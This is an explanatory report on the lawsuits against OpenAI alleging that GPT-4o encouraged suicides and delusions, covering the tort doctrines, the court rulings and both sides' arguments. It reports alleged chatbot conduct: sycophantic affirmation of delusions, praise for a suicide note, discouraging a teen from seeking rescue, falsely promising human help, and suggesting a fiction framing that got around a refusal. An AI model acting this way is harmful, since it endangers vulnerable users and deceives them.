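# Product liability claims against OpenAI over suicides and delusions linked to GPT-4o

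## The GPT-4o lawsuits and the law they invoke

OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. GPT-4o was a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. It also handled speech and images (the "o" stood for "omni"), and for more than a year it was the model most people got when they opened ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. In August 2025 OpenAI made a newer model, GPT-5, the default. After many users protested, the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, then retired it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026.

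Since August 2025, families and former users have sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o encouraged suicides and fed delusions. No court has yet found any of these allegations true. Most of the suits are in California state courts. In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), a ruling on a petition for coordination, grouped twelve of them under the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". The lawyers usually refer to the proceeding by its number, JCCP 5431.

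### The suits

Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first suit in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) listed their claims as wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. Later complaints have made largely the same claims. In a November 25 court filing, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

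The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project had filed seven more suits on November 6. The first is a Seattle firm founded in 2021 to sue social media companies, and the second is an advocacy group that had helped prepare the Raine complaint before leaving that case to the firm Edelson. In October 2024, the two had brought what they describe as the country's first wrongful death suit against an AI company, over a Character.AI chatbot. Four of the seven suits against OpenAI concern deaths. In the other three, the users themselves are suing and allege psychological injury. According to these plaintiffs' petition for coordination, their cases and the Raines' all involve GPT-4o, and all the harm occurred in or after April 2025.

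Two lawsuits filed in December 2025 arose from the same event. On August 5 of that year, in Greenwich, Connecticut, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after months of conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that people close to him were plotting against him. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in state court in San Francisco. Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court in the same city on December 29. The bank's case differs from the earlier ones because it concerns the death of someone who was not the user.

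| Suit | Filed | Court | Brought over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raine | August 26, 2025 | San Francisco | Death of Adam Raine, 16 |
| Shamblin | November 6, 2025 | Los Angeles | Death of Zane Shamblin, 23 |
| Fox | November 6, 2025 | Los Angeles | Death of Joseph Ceccanti, 48 |
| Lacey | November 6, 2025 | San Francisco | Death of Amaurie Lacey, 17 |
| Enneking | November 6, 2025 | San Francisco | Death of Joshua Enneking, 26 |
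| Madden | November 6, 2025 | Los Angeles | Delusions and suicidal thoughts of Hannah Madden, 32 |
| Brooks | November 6, 2025 | Los Angeles | Delusions of Allan Brooks, 48 |
| Irwin | November 6, 2025 | San Francisco | Delusions and suicidal thoughts of Jacob Irwin, 30 |
| First County Bank | December 2025 | San Francisco | Killing of Suzanne Adams, 83 |
| Lyons | December 29, 2025 | Federal court, Northern District of California | Suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg |

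Three more state suits followed in January 2026, DeCruise in San Diego, Jacquez in Alameda County and Gray in Los Angeles. In April an anonymous woman sued, alleging that a former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her while it fed his delusions about her. Harold Kahn, a San Francisco judge, ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Paul Hebert, founder of the AI Recovery Collective, sued on May 6, alleging that OpenAI failed to respond to four notifications about suicide in 2025, according to Tech Observer. In June Kristie Carrier sued over the death of her daughter Alice, 24. Her case was expected to join the coordinated group, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI sued over chatbot's alleged role in young woman's suicide* (2026). In July a man with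 bipolar disorder who had survived a suicide attempt sued, as Carroll reported in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (2026).

Four more plaintiffs sued in San Francisco on October 14. One is the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. The conversations central to his complaint took place in March and April, after OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The plaintiffs can therefore no longer say, as they could in November 2025, that every case concerns GPT-4o.

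### Strict liability, negligence and the other claims

The plaintiffs are applying familiar tort doctrines to a novel situation, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a post on a University of Minnesota law journal's site. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim money. The claims in Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) are typical: strict product liability for defective design and for failure to warn, negligence in design and in failing to warn, breach of California's Unfair Competition Law, wrongful death, and a survival action.

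Strict product liability lets a plaintiff recover for harm caused by a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. California's Supreme Court adopted it in 1963, in a case about a home power tool, reasoning that manufacturers who put defective products on the market should bear the cost of the injuries those products cause. The plaintiff must still prove that there was a product, that it had a defect, and that the defect caused the harm. The suits against OpenAI allege both design defects and failure to warn. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, shared by every unit, rather than a production fault in a single unit. Failure to warn means selling a product without adequate warning of a risk that the maker knew of or could have known of.

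A negligence claim is about the maker's conduct. The plaintiff must show that OpenAI owed a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable care toward another person), that it failed to meet that duty, and that this failure caused the harm. The judge decides whether the duty exists, and the jury normally decides whether the company met it.

Four of the November complaints (Shamblin, Fox, Lacey and Enneking) add a claim of negligence per se, in which the breach of a statute replaces the usual proof of carelessness. All four cite the section of California's Penal Code that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage a suicide. The Shamblin complaint also cites the manslaughter section.

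The remaining claims mostly determine who may recover money and for what. In a wrongful death claim, the family sues for its own loss. A survival action continues the claim the dead person could have brought, which is why many of the plaintiffs sue both for themselves and as "successor-in-interest". The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and plaintiffs use it mainly to seek court orders that would change how a company operates.

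Plaintiffs commonly plead strict liability and negligence together, but doing so matters more than usual here because strict liability applies only to products. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a "software-based service". If the court accepts that description, the strict liability claims will fail regardless of the evidence in the chat logs. The negligence claims are more likely to survive because service providers can also be liable for negligence. They could still fail, however. In 2023 a California trial judge dismissed a negligent design claim against Facebook, reasoning that Facebook was more like a service than a product.

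### What a ruling can settle, and when

A defendant in California can file a demurrer, which argues that a complaint has no basis in law even if the facts it alleges are true. The federal counterpart is a motion to dismiss. Suppose a complaint alleges that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations deepened a user's delusions. The judge would assume this happened and decide whether the law provides a remedy. If the judge sustains the demurrer, the claim fails, though plaintiffs often get a chance to rewrite it. If the judge overrules it, the claim proceeds, but the plaintiffs must still prove it.

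Discovery follows the demurrer, and each side must hand over documents and let the other question its witnesses. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a decision without trial, by arguing that the evidence leaves no real dispute for a jury. Before that, the parties will probably fight over expert testimony. The petition for coordination calls "Sargon" challenges "virtually inevitable", referring to a 2012 decision under which California judges exclude speculative expert opinions. If a judge excluded the plaintiffs' psychiatric experts, the plaintiffs might be unable to prove that a chatbot caused a delusion.

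The best-known American ruling on a chatbot and a suicide came in 2025 in Garcia v. Character Technologies, when a federal court in Florida ruled on a motion to dismiss. The court decided that the mother's allegations, if true, could support most of her claims. It made no finding on whether the chatbot was defective or caused her son's death. The ruling doesn't bind California courts, though a trial judge there may find it persuasive. A ruling by a San Francisco trial judge wouldn't bind the state's other trial courts either, because only a published decision of a California appellate court would do that.

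The disputed issues may be decided at different stages. A judge could decide on the complaints alone whether a chatbot is a product, whether its maker owes a duty to step in during a crisis, and whether a federal statute or the First Amendment bars the suits, because these are largely questions of law. Whether GPT-4o was defective and whether it caused the alleged harm depend far more on evidence.

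### Twelve cases before one judge

On November 14, 2025, the plaintiffs in the seven November suits asked the Judicial Council, which sets policy for California's courts, to coordinate their cases with the Raines' so that one judge would decide those early questions for all of them. Coordination puts suits that share a question of fact or law before a single judge. Unlike in a class action, each plaintiff keeps a separate suit, and the cases may still go to separate trials.

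Their argument for coordinating the eight cases was mostly practical. They estimated that preparing the cases would take testimony from at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, with many of the same people testifying in each case. They expected OpenAI to file much the same demurrer in every case, probably including a First Amendment argument, and feared that judges in different counties would rule on it differently. They also had a helpful precedent. In 1992, an appellate court favored coordinating some 600 breast implant suits involving different manufacturers and designs, and the eight suits over one chatbot looked easier to coordinate.

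Kerschner, Ross and Gibbons (2026) noted in *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* that the Judicial Council assigned a judge in December to consider the petition. The judge, Stephen Murphy, held a hearing on January 30 and granted the petition on February 3. OpenAI filed a brief in support, while two of the plaintiffs, the Raines and First County Bank, opposed it.

Murphy's order does not record their reasons, but the Raines had filed more than two months before anyone else and stood to lose that head start. The order stayed all twelve suits until a coordination trial judge took over. In the meantime, it barred discovery motions and any further proceedings on challenges to the complaints. The parties' only remaining duty was to keep negotiating in good faith over discovery requests already in dispute. Murphy also took OpenAI's own motion for a stay, set for February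 19, off the calendar as moot. OpenAI thus got a stay without having to argue for it separately, along with the prospect of a single ruling on its legal defenses.

Murphy recommended San Francisco as the site and named the First Appellate District as the court to review the coordinated cases. He left out a thirteenth suit, Knowlton, because the court had no sign that the petitioners had given proper notice of it, but said they could raise it again with the trial judge. Neither the order nor the proceeding's title addresses the merits, although the petitioners had proposed a different title, "ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation", and OpenAI disputes that its chatbot is a product.

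### The Soelberg case in federal court

Lyons's suit could not join the coordinated proceeding, which includes only California state cases. In March 2026, OpenAI tried to have Lyons's suit dismissed or put on hold, arguing that it ran parallel to First County Bank's suit. The company relied on the Colorado River doctrine, named after a 1976 Supreme Court case. The doctrine lets a federal court defer to a substantially similar state case in exceptional circumstances.

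On April 13, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt the federal case. The two estates plead the same causes of action against largely the same defendants, but Seeborg found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes his reasoning. A jury could reach different answers on whether GPT-4o encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death and whether it did so in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide. Failure to warn depends on which risk OpenAI knew or should have known about, and a company might have had notice that users could harm themselves but not that they could harm their relatives. Seeborg also wrote that OpenAI had "repeatedly" misstated the law by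 suggesting that federal courts must defer to parallel state proceedings, when the doctrine only permits them to.

The five-page ruling concerns which court hears the case. Seeborg applied a federal doctrine on the division of work between federal and state courts and did not apply any state's product liability law. The decision therefore does not support the claims that ChatGPT is a product, that it was defective, or that OpenAI owed Soelberg a duty. Two judges may now have to take up the same legal questions, and neither has to follow the other. The petitioners had hoped to avoid this kind of inconsistency, and coordination among state courts cannot prevent it.

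### The position in December 2026

The coordinated cases went to Judge Ethan Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court. In early August he approved the leadership team that the plaintiffs had jointly proposed, with four co-lead lawyers, a liaison and a six-member steering committee. He warned that he would change the team if its members could not cooperate, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), which lists Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI. One of the four co-leads is Rachel Lanier, whose firm counted 19 coordinated suits when she was appointed, according to Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. By December 1 there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's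 Suicide* (2026).

The number of lawsuits has grown, but fifteen months after the Raines sued, the coordinated cases seem to have produced no decision on whether any of the plaintiffs' theories holds under California law. Schulman appears not to have ruled on a demurrer, and the San Francisco Focal still describes product versus service as a central question, with each side holding to its position. There is also no public sign of a master complaint (a single document of the allegations all the plaintiffs share), a settlement or a trial date.

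State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida's attorney general sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, in a state court in Highlands County (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). On October 14 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own state's courts, with shared lawyers and complaints that have long passages in common. These are chiefly consumer-protection actions. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main allegation is that the company made unfounded claims that its products were safe, and a secondary one concerns the collection of children's data. The October complaints cite suicides and delusions as examples of harm, but a case about misleading the public does not usually require proof that a chatbot caused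 a particular death. The nine actions, brought under the laws of nine states, are separate from the private suits, and a judgment in any of them would not decide the families' claims in San Francisco.

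## The plaintiffs' case: a product designed to keep vulnerable users talking

The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to hold people's attention, and that the features that did so were dangerous for anyone who was suicidal or losing touch with reality. Their petition for coordination, which the Superior Court of California granted in February 2026, lists five features that all eight original cases challenge. These are persistent memory, human-like expressions of empathy, sycophancy (a tendency to agree with and flatter the user even when the user is wrong or unwell), prompts that prolong the exchange, and round-the-clock availability. The complaints also fault OpenAI for leaving out two safeguards, disengagement (refusing to continue, or ending, a conversation that has become dangerous) and escalation (bringing in a human, such as a parent or a crisis service).

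### Adam Raine

Adam's parents give the most detailed account in *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint* (2025), filed that October. Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork such as geometry, chemistry and Spanish verbs. He also asked which degrees could lead to medical school. Late that fall he wrote that he felt lonely, anxious and numb. ChatGPT explained the idea of emotional numbness and asked whether he wanted to explore his feelings, but did not suggest that he see a professional.

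In December Adam wrote that, when his anxiety was bad, it calmed him to know he could end his life. ChatGPT replied that many anxious people find comfort in imagining an "escape hatch". From January 2025, the Raines allege, it also gave him information about methods of suicide, sometimes along with crisis resources. In one exchange in March it resisted at first, then offered to help if he was asking "from a writing or world-building angle", and answered once he wrote that he was building a character. His parents argue that ChatGPT had shown him how to get around its safeguards, which matters because part of OpenAI's defense is that Adam broke its rules.

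The Raines count four suicide attempts between March 22 and April 4, and Adam described all of them to ChatGPT. Some replies suggested medical attention, but ChatGPT never ended a session and OpenAI never alerted anyone. After Adam described a difficult talk with his mother, ChatGPT replied that it was "wise" to avoid opening up to her for now. He then wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plan in his room so that someone would find it and stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and proposed making their chat "the first place where someone actually sees you". This is probably the most damaging exchange in the case, because ChatGPT discouraged Adam from doing something that might have led someone to save him. In his last days, ChatGPT offered to help him write a farewell letter to his parents. He died on April 11, 2025.

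As evidence of Adam's decline, the Raines also say that he mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. The Moderation API, OpenAI's automatic classifier, estimates the probability that a message contains self-harm, violence or sexual content. According to the Raines, it flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. They say the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and that by March Adam was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT.

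Some of these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The count of 1,275 mentions of suicide mixes warnings with encouragement, because a reply urging someone to call a suicide hotline also counts as a mention. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems tracked the crisis in real time, but they don't explain how their lawyers obtained the scores. Outside developers can run text through the Moderation API, so the lawyers could have scored Adam's chats after his death. In that case, the figures would show what OpenAI could have detected, but not what it had on record at the time. The classifier also scored the last image Adam uploaded, which showed his preparations, at 0%. This weakens the Raines' claim that OpenAI had every capability it needed, although his earlier messages had allegedly produced hundreds of flags by then.

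### The features under attack

GPT-4o's memory, which OpenAI turned on by default, saved details from one conversation for use in later ones. The Raines allege that it built a psychiatric profile of their son Adam, which GPT-4o used to create the illusion of a confidant who understood him better than any person could. They also allege that memory was selective, making replies more personal but not more cautious. The saved details included Adam's age and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline", yet OpenAI had programmed the model to assume innocent intent in each new interaction. In the delusion cases, the plaintiffs allege that memory carried a false belief from one chat into the next and strengthened it.

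The plaintiffs object to empathetic phrases such as "I understand" and "I'm here for you". They argue that such language makes it harder, especially for teenagers, to tell generated text from real care, and so draws users away from the people around them. When Adam wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only the version of Adam that Adam let him see, whereas it had "seen it all".

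The plaintiffs say the model's sycophancy came from the way OpenAI trained it. Training uses a reward signal, a score that determines which kinds of answers the model will produce more often. In spring 2025 OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to rate agreement highly, so a model trained this way may affirm a user's despair or delusion when it ought to challenge it. OpenAI later acknowledged that the change had weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. That admission helps the plaintiffs, but OpenAI released the update on April 25, two weeks after Adam died, and withdrew it within days. The Raines will need other evidence that the model was already sycophantic while he was using it.

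The plaintiffs also object to replies that end with a question or an offer to continue. Adam's parents allege that when he mentioned suicide, ChatGPT expressed concern and then moved on to a longer discussion, often adding that it was there if he wanted to talk more. Adam and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. The plaintiffs infer from this that OpenAI was optimizing for session length. They quote no company document that sets longer sessions as a goal, so this is one of the points where they most need discovery.

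Constant availability is the weakest of the five features on its own, since almost any website is available at 2 a.m. The plaintiffs argue that the features worked in combination. Friends and parents sleep, get tired and sometimes disagree, but in the plaintiffs' account GPT-4o was always there and nearly always affirming, so a user in distress had less and less reason to turn to anyone else.

### The missing hard stop

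The best-documented part of the Raines' case is their history of OpenAI's written rules. The company's 2022 guidelines classed self-harm as inappropriate content, which ChatGPT was to refuse with a reply such as "I can't answer that". On May 8, 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI replaced those guidelines with the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Under the Model Spec, the assistant was to give users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources, and it "should not change or quit the conversation". A revision on February 12, 2025, left suicide and self-harm off the list of disallowed content and covered them in a section headed "Take extra care in risky situations".

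The Raines argue that these instructions contradicted each other. ChatGPT had to keep talking about self-harm without encouraging it. It also had to refuse dangerous requests while assuming the best intentions and not asking users what they meant. They also say that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April, after the February revision, and that messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. But his condition was worsening over the same months, so the timing alone can't show that the revision caused these increases.

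The documents show that OpenAI instructed its model to stay in these conversations. But the 2022 rule, as the Raines quote it, covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, and they read it as a ban on any discussion of suicide, even with someone asking for help. The February 2025 version also prohibited the assistant from encouraging or enabling self-harm. Much of what ChatGPT allegedly wrote to Adam therefore broke OpenAI's published rules, and his parents have to show that the design made such failures likely. They are also inconsistent about when the refusals ended. In their account of the facts, they give May 2024, before Adam became a regular user, but in their design-defect claim they give February 2025.

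The Raines point to copyright to show that a hard stop was feasible. ChatGPT refuses to reproduce the full text of a book, so OpenAI evidently knew how to block a category of request. But the refusals they quote turn down a single request and leave the conversation open, and in one ChatGPT invites the user to ask for something else. These refusals are good evidence that OpenAI could have refused to discuss methods of suicide, but weaker evidence that it already had a way to end conversations. The Raines also cite an open letter from clinicians, published in September 2025, which recommends something closer to a redirection than to a shutdown. ChatGPT would respond to any suicidal statement by stating that it is not human and directing the user to a trusted person or a crisis line.

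### The launch of GPT-4o

According to the Raines, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but Altman moved the launch to May 13 when he learned that Google would present its new Gemini model on May 14. Citing press reports, the Raines allege that the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. They also allege that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers try to make a system cause harm. An employee later complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned the day after the launch. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team, left a few days later and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

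All this suggests haste, but its connection to Adam's death is indirect. The staff who described their work as "squeezed" belonged to a team that assessed catastrophic risks. A few more weeks of that work might not have shown how the model would respond to a suicidal teenager over several months.

The Raines also allege that OpenAI originally tested GPT-4o with single prompts, asking one harmful question and recording one answer. They infer this from the system card, a report on a model's tests and risks, that OpenAI published when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-4o scored 100% for handling requests for self-harm instructions on single-prompt tests, but 73.5% on tests with several rounds of conversation. If they are right, OpenAI's original safety tests did not cover the long conversations it designed GPT-4o to have.

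On the day the Raines first sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The Raines plead this as a defect but also call it a distraction from OpenAI's decision to abandon its refusal rule, because ChatGPT sometimes gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange. A jury could accept both explanations, though only the second describes a deliberate choice to let the model discuss suicide.

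### Zane Shamblin

Zane Shamblin died on July 25, 2025, at age 23, two months after finishing a master's degree. Age checks and parental controls would not have protected him, so his parents' case depends more on how ChatGPT should respond to any user in crisis. *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Amended Complaint* (2026) compares his earlier chats with later ones. In November 2023, when he asked ChatGPT how it was going, it answered that it was a computer program without feelings. In January 2024, it encouraged him to see a therapist. By the end of 2024, it was greeting him with jokes and slang, and by summer 2025 its replies included "i love you".

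The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of GPT-4o. Shamblin's parents acknowledge that ChatGPT had begun discussing personal topics with him by January 2024, four months before that model came out. He also wrote in slang, and ChatGPT's later replies resembled his style. The plaintiffs would answer that this mirroring is part of the design they are challenging.

Shamblin stopped answering his parents' calls in June 2025. He told ChatGPT that he felt guilty for ignoring his mother's birthday, and it replied that he didn't owe anyone his presence. On June 17 his parents asked the police to check on him because his phone had not moved for days. ChatGPT afterward described the visit as a violation. The complaint contrasts these messages with affectionate texts from his family to argue that the hostility was new. But on July 4 ChatGPT also offered to help him write a short message to his siblings.

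That same day, a message told Shamblin that a human would take over the conversation. When he asked whether ChatGPT could really do that, it answered that it could not and that the message appeared automatically. A chatbot's description of its own workings is poor evidence, so it would take discovery to establish whether OpenAI had scripted the message or the model had made it up. If OpenAI scripted it, this would be the allegation most like an ordinary product defect, because the message would have promised a safety feature that did not exist.

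His last conversation with ChatGPT ran from about 11:35 p.m. to 4:11 a.m., and his parents attached a transcript to their complaint. Early on, he told it that he had written a suicide note and planned to die that night. They allege that it praised the note, dismissed his worry about missing his brother's graduation and repeatedly asked whether he was ready. By their count, it wrote "i love you" five times and mentioned the 988 crisis line once. Near the end, he sent nearly the same farewell eight times. Five of the replies promised human help that never came, and the others encouraged him. His parents see the repetition as a sign he was still undecided.

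CNN reviewed more than 70 pages of the messages, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Encouraged Their Son's Suicide* (2025). KTVZ, an Oregon television station, carried a report that ChatGPT first gave a hotline number about four and a half hours into that conversation.

Parts of the legal argument fit Shamblin's case less well, apparently because his lawyers adapted them from the Raines' complaint. One passage refers to "minor users like Zane", and others allege that ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions for suicide. Tech Justice Law, which represents the family, repeats that allegation on its website. The conversations quoted in his complaint contain much encouragement but no such instructions.

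### Allan Brooks and the delusion cases

Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario, had used ChatGPT for more than two years as what his complaint calls a "resource tool". He had no history of mental illness, according to the passages of the complaint quoted by Fortune (2025). By Tech Justice Law's count, he then spent more than 300 hours on it over 21 days, or about 14 hours a day. Canadian Lawyer's *Ontario recruiter sues OpenAI, alleging unsafe product design* reports that Brooks wrote 90,000 words to ChatGPT, which convinced him that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could break the encryption behind global payments and power a levitation machine. At ChatGPT's urging, he contacted security experts and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency, to warn them.

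Brooks alleges that OpenAI changed the product without telling him. He says that successive updates made it more affirming and human-like, and that it copied his writing style and used stored memories to generate follow-up questions. He withdrew from his family and his business, and he claims financial loss and damage to his reputation. Other survivors allege involuntary commitment and debt, according to Tech Justice Law Project.

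OpenAI's abandoned refusal rule gives Brooks's claim little support, because a rule about self-harm would not have stopped a conversation about mathematics. His case depends on ChatGPT's sycophancy, its memory and the prompts that kept him talking. It therefore tests the plaintiffs' broader theory that the design is dangerous even when nobody mentions suicide.

In their complaint, the Shamblins propose "aberrant salience", in which a person attaches great significance to neutral events, as a psychological mechanism for such cases. They say a chatbot that affirms each interpretation may strengthen the resulting belief. Most of the studies they cite for this mechanism are about psychosis in general. They prefer the term "AI-related delusional disorder", which is not an established diagnosis, and accept that its scope and prevalence need more research. The petition for coordination applies that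 term to all eight cases, including Adam Raine's, although his parents' complaint doesn't describe him as delusional.

### What the allegations rest on

Plaintiffs who lack first-hand knowledge of a fact can plead it "on information and belief", meaning that they believe it and expect to find evidence for it. This is normal before discovery. The Raines formally plead everything this way except their own experiences and actions, but the support they and the Shamblins offer for their allegations varies widely.

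| Allegation | Support offered |
|---|---|
| What ChatGPT wrote to Adam Raine and Zane Shamblin | Chat logs, with a transcript of Shamblin's last conversation attached |
| Changes to the rules on suicide and self-harm | OpenAI's guidelines and Model Spec |
| Weaker safeguards in long conversations | OpenAI's system card and blog post |
| One week of safety testing | Press reports |
| Altman's refusal to allow more red teaming | No source named |
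| A sharp rise in crisis conversations in OpenAI's internal data | Information and belief |
| OpenAI's use of Shamblin's chats to train its models | Information and belief |
| An intention to make users dependent | Inference from the features, the rules and the chats |

The chat logs are strong evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, though the families' lawyers chose the excerpts and shortened some of them. The families have the least evidence about what OpenAI's leaders knew and intended. That gap matters most for punitive damages, which the families seek on the ground that OpenAI consciously disregarded its users' safety.

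### Why the plaintiffs attack the design

GPT-4o generated its replies to Adam Raine for him alone, and no employee wrote or approved them. The plaintiffs therefore focus on decisions that people at OpenAI made and that affected every user, such as turning memory on by default, choosing a reward signal or instructing the model not to quit a conversation. These decisions fit the idea of a design defect, and they let plaintiffs with very different stories rely on the same witnesses and documents. The Lacey and Shamblin complaints each call the death the foreseeable consequence of an intentional decision to curtail safety testing, in almost identical words.

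Challenging the product's design rather than particular words also makes it harder for OpenAI to raise potential defenses under the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal statute that protects online services from liability for other people's content. A claim that OpenAI should have built in a hard stop doesn't require a court to decide which opinions a chatbot may express.

The plaintiffs still have to rely on what ChatGPT wrote. Sycophancy and simulated empathy show up only in the text, and without the chats there would be little proof that the design hurt anyone. The Raines' own test of what a reasonable consumer would expect refers to suicide instructions and encouragement that ChatGPT wrote. OpenAI can use this reliance on the text to argue that the suits are really about speech.

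### The claims and the remedies

The Raines bring the usual seven claims, from strict product liability to a survival action. Brooks brings five of them, leaving out wrongful death and survival because he is alive. The Shamblins bring all seven plus two claims of negligence per se, one for each criminal statute they cite. Tech Justice Law describes them as the first plaintiffs to accuse OpenAI of manslaughter, but their case is a civil suit for money and court orders, not a criminal prosecution.

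As part of the unfair competition claim, both families allege that ChatGPT in effect practiced psychotherapy without a license by using open-ended questions and clinical empathy to change how users felt. McGuireWoods, a defense firm, calls this an "unconventional consumer claim" in *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

Two suits from 2026 focus more on how OpenAI handled a particular user. In *Doe v. OpenAI, Complaint* (2026), the woman who alleges that a former boyfriend used ChatGPT to harass her makes negligent entrustment her first claim. That doctrine makes a person liable for supplying something to someone who is likely to use it dangerously. In *Lines v. OpenAI, Complaint* (2026), Michael Lines adds negligent undertaking, which applies when someone takes on the task of protecting another person and does it carelessly.

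All the families want damages, and the Raines also want Adam's subscription fees returned. The Shamblins argue that ChatGPT's terms of use are void. They say the terms require arbitration and limit OpenAI's liability to $100 or the fees paid, whichever is greater. The Shamblins also ask for "algorithmic disgorgement", a remedy that requires a company to give up models built on data it should not have used. In the body of their complaint, the Raines ask for the deletion of models and training data derived from conversations with Adam and other minors, but they leave this out of their final list of requests.

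The Raines mostly ask for changes to the product. They want a court to order age verification, parental consent and controls for minors, reports to parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts, prominent warnings about dependency, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. They also want refusals that users cannot get around and automatic termination of any conversation in which "self-harm or suicide methods are discussed". As drafted, the termination order would cover adults as well as minors, with no exception for fiction, research or people seeking help.

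## OpenAI's case: a general tool, used against its rules

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a general-purpose tool, that Adam Raine used it in ways its rules prohibited, and that his suicidal thoughts began years before he first used it. The company made this case on November 25, 2025, in its answer to the Raines' suit, the filing in which a defendant responds to the allegations and lists its defenses. OpenAI had not yet responded directly to the seven suits filed earlier that month, according to NBC News's *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* (2025), so the Raine answer became the main public statement of its position.

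OpenAI also rejects the idea behind all the suits, that it built ChatGPT to keep people talking. When the Raines sued in August, the company said its goal was to be helpful to people, not to hold their attention (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

### The fuller chat record

OpenAI mainly objects that the Raines' account leaves things out. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), a statement issued the same day as its answer, the company wrote that the original complaint had quoted selectively from Adam's chats. It said its answer included "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances".

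According to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal (2025), OpenAI says Adam told ChatGPT that he had shown serious risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources or people he trusted more than 100 times. It also says that in his last weeks he wrote that he had repeatedly asked people for help and been ignored. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that he had also looked for information about suicide elsewhere. OpenAI thus presents ChatGPT as one influence among many on a boy who was already in danger.

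These claims rest largely on the chats, which are also the Raines' best evidence. Outsiders couldn't check the claims in November, because OpenAI quoted only some passages and filed the transcripts under seal. On December 17 OpenAI added that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, and that OpenAI would follow the court's decision on what to make public. The family's choice suggests they don't expect the full record to contradict them, though they could be wrong.

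OpenAI's best-supported claim is that ChatGPT referred Adam to help. His father saw helpline messages "again and again" in the chats, according to a New York Times report preserved in the AI Incident Database. The Washington Post (2025) examined account data supplied by the family's lawyers and counted 74 warnings against suicide. OpenAI's figure may be higher because it includes suggestions to talk to trusted people. The Post also counted 243 mentions of one method of suicide by ChatGPT, according to The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*.

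A hundred referrals is also modest compared with the 377 messages that the Raines say OpenAI's classifier flagged for self-harm. That is roughly one referral for every four flagged messages. What ChatGPT wrote after giving the hotline number probably matters more than how often it gave it. Daily Journal reported that when OpenAI admitted its safeguards weaken in long conversations, its example was a chat in which ChatGPT first gives a hotline number and later goes against those safeguards. OpenAI's count can therefore be accurate even if the safeguards failed in the way the Raines allege.

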